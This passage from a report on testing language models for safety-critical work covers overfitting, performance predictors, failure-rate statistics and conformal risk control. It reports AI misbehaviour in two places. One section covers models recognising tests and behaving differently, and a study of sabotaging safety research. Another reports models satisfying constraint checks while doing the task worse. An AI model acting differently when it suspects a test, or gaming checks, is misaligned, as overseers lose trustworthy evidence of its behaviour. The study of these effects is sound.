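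| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Only the IFBench gain is evidence of generalisation, because the training included IFEval's own constraint types. Most of that gain came at the expense of general answer quality. A judge model that ignored the constraints and rated only how well each answer met the underlying request gave higher ratings to the model from before this training. In one extreme case, the prompt contained a question about pricing flowers and a list of words to include, and the trained model repeated the words without solving the problem. Adding the quality score prevented most of the damage but also removed about three quarters of the IFBench gain. Other skills changed much less, with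 MMLU falling by 2.3 points and GSM8K by 1.1.

The same trade-off could occur in a model that reads an engineer's logs. Rewarding it for always including a valve number, a time and a one-word verdict could produce perfectly formatted reports with wrong verdicts.

Current models still find constraints of this kind difficult. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents and scored them on the weighted share of constraints they satisfied. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks whose constraints each applied to a single section. When constraints applied to the whole response, as they do in IFBench, no model exceeded 0.85 on either of two test sets. Kimi K3 averaged 0.84, GPT-5.5 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 0.65.

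These scores cannot be compared with IFBench's because they give partial credit and include requirements about content. A judge model marked the content requirements and agreed only moderately with people (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). The models' ranking also depended on the type of task. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, matched GPT-5.5 on constraints that applied to the whole response, but averaged only 0.59 on constraints that applied to sections. Goldstein and colleagues also found that training on Pyatkin's constraints barely improved performance on their benchmark, and that models often learned to satisfy the checks while doing the task itself less well.

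### Keeping some tests out of sight

Even without leaked data, developers can overfit to a benchmark by repeatedly choosing whatever raises its score. The Tülu 3 project measured this effect with two suites of tests. Lambert and colleagues consulted the development suite while choosing data and training methods. They designed the unseen suite separately and did not look at their models' scores on it until the models were finished. For most skills, each suite had its own test, such as MATH in the development suite and DeepMind Mathematics in the unseen suite.

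For exact instructions, the unseen test was IFEval-OOD, a set of 52 new constraints that preceded IFBench. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. In an ablation on an earlier stage of this model, removing a collection of synthetic training examples, some written to teach exact instructions, cut the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. The IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. The data had therefore added 19 points on the test the developers were tracking and nothing on the unseen one. This is better evidence of overfitting than the gap between the finished model's two scores, because IFEval-OOD is also a harder test.

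The unseen suite also revealed a problem on mathematics tasks. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The models had learned to use LaTeX and did so on DeepMind Mathematics too, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted the answers.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that their methods generalise well overall, because the finished models had the best average on both suites. Some individual scores fell, however. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the unseen coding test dropped from 11.5 to 7.4 over the later stages of training, although that test has only 148 problems.

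The same procedure would suit a supplier of safety-critical models. People outside the development team would write the unseen tests, and nobody would run them until the model, the prompt and the marking rules were final. The supplier would then report every result. Once developers have used those results to improve the next version, the tests are no longer unseen and the assessor needs new ones.

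However, Tülu 3's unseen suite covered every core skill except safety. The project's safety scores measure whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. These scores therefore come only from tests that the developers could consult while they worked, so it is unknown how far they would have fallen on new tests.

### When the model recognises a test

A clean test can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The test cases would then no longer be exchangeable with real ones, however carefully the testers sampled them.

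In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and found no instances. The study, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they may miss cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it, and include cases where it mentioned one but still treated the situation as real.

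The team also asked models to distinguish simulated work from records of real use by the institute's staff. The models did little better than chance on ordinary coding tasks, but they could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

Making a simulation more realistic may not solve this problem, because the dangerous event itself looks suspicious. A model that reads routine log entries every day might reasonably classify a report of a gas leak as a drill. Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be representative if the same tasks would raise the same suspicion in real use. That offers little reassurance for a refinery, because the model might then also treat a real leak as a test.

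## Can performance on a new task be predicted before the model is used on it?

Even a clean test score describes only the tasks in the test. When an operator gives the model a new task, someone has to estimate its chance of success from results on other tasks. Researchers have built automatic predictors for this and studied how well people predict success by intuition. The best predictors are clearly better than guessing, but they are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, where operators need them most.

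### What an average leaves out

An average score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which got 62% of a set of about 3,800 science questions right. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%.

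Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability can also give very different average scores. A 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks meant to test reasoning. Some benchmarks mostly measure something other than what their designers intended. MedCalcBench was designed to test medical calculation, but the only ability it tested over a wide enough range of difficulty was finding details in a text.

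In the supplement to that paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that real cases may be harder or easier than test cases, and that nobody can test a general model on every task it might receive. Testing a closely related task doesn't solve the problem either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model that predicts some fields of a dataset well often fails to predict another field well.

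An average also gives every case the same chance of success. If the refinery's log reader is right 94% of the time, an engineer can't tell from that figure which logs it will misread.

### Matching demands with abilities

Zhou and Pacchiardi's method rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

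GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, following written descriptions of each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs.

The next step is to run a model on all the questions and build its ability profile. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. A simple curve of this kind is

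p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where p is the chance of success, d is the question's demand, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance is 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model gets about half of the level-4 questions right, which is much weaker than the everyday meaning of being able to do something.

Suppose the refinery asks its model to list every valve that a 12-page log does not record as closed, a task the model has never done. The table shows invented ratings on three of the scales, with k set to 1.5.

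| Scale | Demand of the question | Ability of the model | Chance of success if only this scale mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding details in a text | 4 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4.3 | 97% |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | 4.0 | 82% |

The model will probably fail, and the profile suggests that the log's length is the reason. If splitting the log into pages lowered the first demand to 2, the model's chance of success on that scale would rise to 86%.

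The researchers combine the scales into one prediction with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. They train it on the model's past successes and failures, and it uses the 19 ratings of a new question to estimate the probability that the model will succeed. If the model had succeeded on about three in ten earlier questions with ratings like those of the valve question, the forest would return roughly 30%. It makes this prediction before the model is given the question. Once the ratings exist, training the forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

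### The drop on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the method's predictions on 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and several sizes of Llama.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1. A coin toss scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every question.

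Calibration is whether the predicted chances match the actual success rates. The researchers sorted predictions into ten bins and calculated

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |actual success rate in b − average prediction in b|

where n_b is the number of questions in bin b and N is the total. If the questions in a bin have an average predicted chance of 80% and the model gets 78% of them right, the error for that bin is 0.02.

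The table shows average AUROC in three tests. In the first, the predictor had seen other questions from the same tasks. In the other two, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks. They compared the random forest with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. The figures come from a preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025).

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
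|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model fine-tuned to predict success | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest using word statistics | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, demand ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned language model, though their calibration error was lower (0.01 against 0.04). They discriminated better on new material, with an AUROC of 0.747. Even then, if a question the model being assessed answered correctly is paired with one it got wrong, the one it got wrong has the higher predicted chance of success in about a quarter of pairs.

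The drop was larger for some of the strongest models. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers attribute the general decline to training questions that left many combinations of demands uncovered and included too few hard enough to challenge the best models. They expect broader training data to restore the lost accuracy, but have not shown that it would.

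Calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, but a well-calibrated predictor may still not identify any of the model's failures. A predictor that gave every question an 84% chance of being answered correctly would be perfectly calibrated for a model that got 84% right. The calibration error is also an average over all bins, so it could be low even if the predictor was overconfident about the few cases it rated safest.

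Real cases are likely to be harder to predict than these. Zhou's team left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The 20 benchmarks came from nine papers, and several test reasoning about time, so the training data may have included benchmarks similar to the withheld one. GPT-4o's ratings could also be wrong. For example, it could rate a log as easy because it doesn't recognise a crew's private nickname for a valve.

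### Forecasting from a description

Sometimes there is only a plan to use the model, with no questions to rate yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can forecast a benchmark score from a written description of the task. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model described the task, the data and the scoring method, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. The forecasting model then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

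GPT-5 was the best forecaster, with an average error of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 for those from 2025. Always guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. To check that GPT-5 was not just reproducing published results from its training data, the researchers also had it forecast 79 scores from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its accuracy.

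GPT-5 was better at ranking benchmark subsets by difficulty than at predicting exact scores. Given two subsets of the same benchmark under otherwise identical conditions, it picked the harder one substantially more often than chance, especially when the difference in difficulty was large. This could help a safety team decide what to test first.

The team also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In 34 cases, the forecaster had relied too much on the score that guessing would give. In 32, it had underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps, and in 22 it had assumed that a generally capable model would be equally capable at the specific task. The last two mistakes are worrying for safety because they would usually make a forecast too optimistic.

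An average error of 15 points is too large for an approval decision. If the refinery requires 90% accuracy and the forecast is 92%, the true score could easily be below 80%. Even a perfect forecast would give only an average, so an engineer could not use it to identify which logs the model will misread. Park and colleagues present the method as a way to prioritise tests. They note that the descriptions came from finished papers, which contain details that an early proposal might lack. They also predicted scores for only two models, both now old.

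*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that a model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Park and colleagues review other methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a small pilot run, but these need some test questions and a model to run on them.

### People as predictors

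In practice, users often decide whether to give a model a case after seeing it answer a few questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 tasks. For example, a participant might learn that someone answered one question correctly, then judge how likely that person was to answer a different one correctly.

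People's judgements about where a model would succeed were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but the models did not always succeed where people expected. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. This can happen because a strong answer leads people to trust a model with related questions, which it may get wrong.

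*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who developed the demand scales, examined the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models did better on questions that people consider easy, but users could not count on them to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty. Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas larger models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers more often, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

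Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of these effects is unknown. Vafa's finding about people may well outlast the results for particular models, because it concerns how users reason.

Later work provides some indirect evidence. Zhou and Pacchiardi's team found that success falls fairly smoothly as a task's demands rise, so the right ratings of those demands may predict some failures that look erratic to a user. Even so, GPT-4o scored 98.9%, or about one wrong answer in 90, on a set of date calculations that the team rated as undemanding throughout. Some of these errors could be faults in the test.

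Expertise may help people only a little when they predict a model's scores. In a pilot by Park and colleagues, seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each forecast 20 benchmark scores from descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better on the same items. The sample is too small to show that people in general forecast worse than GPT-5, but the result suggests that an engineer's impression from a short demonstration is a poor basis for approving a new task.

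### How good would a predictor have to be?

Suppose a predictor decides which cases the refinery may hand to the model and which go to a person. What matters then is how often the model fails on the cases it receives. This is

failure rate on accepted cases = f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)·s)

where f is the model's failure rate on all cases, m is the share of failures that the predictor wrongly accepts, and s is the share of successes that it accepts.

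Suppose the model fails on 10% of cases, the refinery can tolerate one failure per 1,000 accepted cases, and the predictor should accept 80% of the cases the model would get right. Then m can be at most 0.7%, so the predictor must catch more than 99% of failures. The table shows the AUROC this requires, assuming the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

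| AUROC | Share of failures accepted | Failure rate on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (about the result on new benchmarks) | 46% | 5.9% |
| 0.84 (about the result on familiar tasks) | 29% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

With a stricter threshold that accepts only 20% of the good cases, an AUROC of 0.75 would still leave a failure rate of about 2%, which is 20 times the limit. If the model failed on only 1% of cases, the required AUROC would fall to about 0.94 under the same assumptions.

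These figures are illustrative. An assessor would want to measure m directly at the chosen threshold, and would have to count dangerous failures separately because the published predictors treat all wrong answers alike. For an unforeseen task, both f and m are unknown, and the results on new benchmarks suggest that m would be higher than on familiar tasks.

Current predictors are more useful for refusing cases than for approving them. Zhou and Pacchiardi's team suggest that a system could decline a question, or pass it to a person, when the question demands more than the model can reliably handle. An engineer has to read any log that the predictor wrongly rejects, but a wrongly accepted log may lead a fitter to open a pipe that is still under pressure.

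## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

Automatic predictors can't yet be trusted to approve unfamiliar cases, so an assessor needs direct evidence of how often a model fails. The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. A long enough run is practical when the acceptable failure rate is moderate, but not when it is as low as aviation requires. A claim about new tasks also requires a sample of tasks, which is much harder to get than a sample of test items.

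### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, whatever happened on the other cases. The chance that it passes n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, this supports a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

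If the refinery can tolerate one wrong "yes" in 10,000 logs, its log reader must process about 30,000 logs without a wrong "yes". Running the model on them is quick, but an engineer who spent five minutes finding the right answer for each log would need 2,500 hours. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 logs, and the testers must choose the plan before they see any results.

Safety tests for language models are usually too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight suites of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that answers one prompt in 10,000 harmfully would have an 81% chance of completing that suite without a harmful answer. Kaur argues that such tests are still informative about common failures, since 299 harmless answers in a row are enough to support a failure rate below 1%.

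### A billion hours and 275 million miles

An often quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure, the most severe kind, per billion hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ, which is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Such a strict target is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

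Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 10 billion hours on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

The two NASA researchers also looked for ways to avoid this problem. Programmers fix bugs as they test, so one option was to extrapolate from the improvement so far. In data from one program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

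Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of the same program, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are rare enough. Language models trained on overlapping text may well share mistakes too, so agreement between two of them does not remove the need for testing.

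Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a day in service and ten a second in testing, the wait for a first failure falls to 1.3 years. The refinery's log reader is similar. The supply of realistic logs with known answers is the main limit on testing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an observer who begins with no information, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

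t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Past UK nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

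If the cars do have fatal accidents, as one would expect over such distances, the test must cover many more miles. If their fatality rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Injuries are far more common, so the same fleet could show in two months that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, provided that it injured nobody.

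### Adding earlier evidence

Critics of these calculations reply that engineers usually have evidence about a system before they test it, from design reviews, simulations and the records of similar systems. An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence with test results, but normally has to specify a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. Few people can justify such a complete description, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when tests produce few or no failures.

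Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. In the version described by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states an engineering goal ε, a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and a lower limit on how good the system could possibly be. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least confidence in the required rate p. When there are no failures, this worst case puts probability θ on a failure rate of ε and the remaining probability on a rate only just above p, because a system that narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest to catch. After n passes, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

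c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao's team set a goal that self-driving cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars had met that goal, 69 million miles without a fatality were enough to support the claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, it took 476 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

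The table applies the formula to the refinery's limit of one failure in 10,000, with a goal of one in a million and a required confidence of 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Logs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor was confident enough to approve the system before testing it, so the approval depends on where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. In the refinery, this could be a switch that keeps a flange locked while the pipe is under pressure. The safety claim would then cover the model and the switch together.

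Strong prior confidence in a language model on its own is much harder to justify. The supplier's record could be offered as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous attempts, an observer who began with no information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Reaching 90% takes eight successes. For the refinery, each success would have to be a similar model with a demonstrated failure rate below one in a million, and demonstrating that by testing takes about 3 million cases per model. Probably no supplier has such a record.

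The method also requires much more testing than the classical one once failures occur. If the cars in Zhao's example had 43 fatal accidents during testing, supporting a rate 20% below the human rate would take 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. Like the zero-failure bound, this version treats every mile as independent and equally risky. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the assessor state how confident they are that failures cluster.

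### Many items, few tasks

Lack of independence is an even bigger problem for tests of language models, because their items usually come in groups. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 20 tasks with 500 items each. If the model misunderstands one task, it may fail hundreds of items for the same reason, so the 10,000 results contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

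DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per task and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same task. If ρ is 0, the grouping makes no difference. If it is 1, all items in a task pass or fail together and each task counts as a single observation. With 500 items per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. The 10,000 items are then worth about 10,000/50.9, or 196 independent ones.

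Adding items to the same 20 tasks would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.1 = 200. Spreading the same number of items over more tasks would help a lot.

| Tasks | Items per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 200 | 50 | 5.9 | 1,695 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.4 | 7,143 |

If the model passed all 10,000 items in the first row, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate below 0.03%, provided the items were treated as independent. Using the effective sample size of 196 raises the bound to about 1.5%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and recommends a statistical model of the grouping itself. A run with no failures also provides no estimate of ρ, which has to come from other tests or from a cautious guess.

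The usual corrections are also unreliable when there are few tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how strongly results within a group agree. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, notes that this method understates uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated data, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. With 20 tasks, an assessor should therefore be wary of a standard formula even if the supplier has allowed for clustering.

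Published results don't always make clear what is being counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't tell from these figures what share of answers were harmful, which is what matters to someone who receives one answer at a time.

### Sampling tasks instead of items

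These corrections all concern the average failure rate over items. An operator who wants to give the model a new task needs to know what proportion of tasks the model can do. To estimate that, a tester counts each task once, as a pass or a fail, and applies the zero-failure bound to tasks instead of items. If the tester samples 299 tasks and the model passes all of them, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the model would pass at least 99% of such tasks, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

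If a model passes all 20 tasks in a test, the same calculation supports only a pass rate of at least 86%. Passing all 119 of Wang and colleagues' held-out English tasks, a large set for this research, would raise that minimum to 97.5%.

The number of test items needed depends on what counts as passing a task. If a task passes only when the model makes no dangerous error on 3,000 items, enough to support an error rate below one in 1,000, then testing 299 tasks requires nearly 900,000 items. Even after this testing, one task in 100 might fail, and the results would not show which one.

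A second calculation uses the tasks' scores instead of a pass mark. Suppose the tested tasks and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Each of the n + 1 tasks is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the next task scores below all n tested ones is at most 1/(n + 1). With 20 tested tasks, that is at most 4.8%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, and conformal methods build on the same idea.

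The 4.8% figure offers limited reassurance because the calculation doesn't limit how far the next task could score below the previous worst. The figure is also an average over all the sets of 20 tasks that the tester might have drawn, so the real chance is higher if the chosen set happened to be easy. The risk also grows as operators add tasks. With n tested tasks and k new ones, the chance that a new task has the worst score overall can be as high as k/(n + k). For 20 tested tasks and 20 new ones, the chance is up to one half, which matches Littlewood and Strigini's even odds that a system will run as long again without failure.

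### When the sample does not match real use

Both calculations about tasks need a random sample, but nobody has a list of future tasks to draw from. Testers can only choose tasks they have thought of, while operators choose tasks for other reasons and may well move on to harder ones because the easy ones went well. A company could randomly sample the requests its staff made last year, which would support a claim about requests like those.

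Test prompts can also differ from the prompts a model receives in service. Kaur compared two suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from users. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the suites may still be closer to what attackers type. But without an argument linking the tested cases to the real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in service.

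Even a random sample can miss the cases that matter most. Suppose one log in 50,000 describes a valve fitted backwards, and the model wrongly clears the pipe every time it reads such a log. If it makes no other errors, it still meets the refinery's limit of one failure in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 logs has a 55% chance of containing none of these cases, yet a company that reads 1,000 logs a day across its sites would encounter one every 50 days on average.

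Engineers can deal with this by testing dangerous situations separately. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ_g w_g p_g

where w_g is the share of cases in group g and p_g is the failure rate within it. Testers can collect or write 3,000 logs about reversed valves and set a strict limit on p_g for that group, however rare it is. For that, someone has to think of reversed valves first. In a physical structure, engineers can also test beyond the expected load and infer that it will hold under a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software rarely allows this inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress.

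Finally, all these calculations apply to one fixed system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Conservative Bayesian inference can carry over some evidence from an earlier version, but a little doubt about the new version greatly increases the testing needed. In Zhao's example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets its engineering goal.

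A refinery that reads ten logs a day would take more than eight years to collect 30,000 in service, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. But the refinery can keep its marked logs and run each new version on all of them within hours, whereas a car maker has to drive the miles again. This works only if the supplier has never trained on the logs or used the results to adjust the model.

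## What can statistical certificates and formal proofs guarantee?

A refinery that keeps its marked logs can estimate how often its log reader fails, and some methods turn those results into a formal bound on the failure rate. Others adjust the system, for instance by making it decline more cases, until a chosen bound holds. A formal proof covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. All of these methods need a precise description of either the inputs or the acceptable outputs, and an engineer may have neither for an unforeseen task.

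### Sampling from a written specification

*Lumos* produces the simplest kind of statistical certificate. A developer writes a program that generates random prompts, along with a rule for marking the responses. *Lumos* runs the program many times, counts the passes and calculates bounds on the true pass rate. It needs no access to the model's parameters.

One of its specifications, "Braking in Rain", tests whether a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can tell when a car must stop. The program places a barrier or nothing ahead of the car, sets the weather to heavy rain and renders the scene in a driving simulator. It then prompts the model to answer whether the car needs to stop. The correct answer is "yes" if there is a barrier and "no" otherwise.

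From k passes in n runs, *Lumos* calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, whose two ends satisfy

P(X ≥ k | p_low) = δ/2 and P(X ≤ k | p_high) = δ/2

where X is the number of passes in n independent runs and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For example, 12 passes in 200 runs give an interval from 3% to 10%. Even 200 passes in 200 runs would certify only a pass rate above about 98%.

The table shows the certified pass rates of two 7-billion-parameter models in two of the three driving tests, with 200 runs per result.

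| Test | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Right turn | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |

In the *Lumos* test of right turns in rain, the road is always clear and the correct answer is always "yes", so every failure is a case of too much caution. *Lumos* nevertheless presents Qwen2-VL's result as a critical safety failure. The braking results are harder to interpret, because *Lumos* counts missed barriers and needless stops together as failures. Llava missed at least one barrier directly ahead and answered that the road was clear. To find out how often that happens, an assessor would need a separate certificate for scenes with a barrier.

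These intervals are valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. They may not be if a model that marks the answers retains earlier ones, or if its supplier updates it during the test. The bounds also cover only the scenes that the program can generate, which are simulated images with a few kinds of object.

### Choosing when to decline

Conformal risk control adjusts a system instead of only measuring it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with a system that has one adjustable setting, λ, and raising λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose the log reader reports its confidence in each answer and declines to answer when that confidence is below λ, so an engineer reads the log instead. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or a refusal.

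The refinery then tests the system on calibration cases, which are past logs with known answers, and chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, R̂(λ) is the average loss on them, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. If no value satisfies this, the system uses its most cautious setting, which here means declining every log.

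The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the next log, whose loss is unknown, by setting that loss to B, the largest possible value. The rule requires the average loss over all n + 1 logs to be at most α. If the calibration logs and the next one are exchangeable, the next log is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α.

With 500 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1 and a target of 5%, the measured risk must be at most

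(501 × 0.05 − 1) / 500 = 4.81%

This allows 24 wrong answers. The table shows invented results for four thresholds.

| Confidence threshold λ | Logs answered | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as a share of all 500 logs | Wrong answers as a share of logs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 45 | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.7 | 360 | 27 | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 2.0% | 5.0% |

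The refinery would choose 0.8. This guarantees that the model will give a wrong answer on at most 5% of all logs, counting declined logs in the total.

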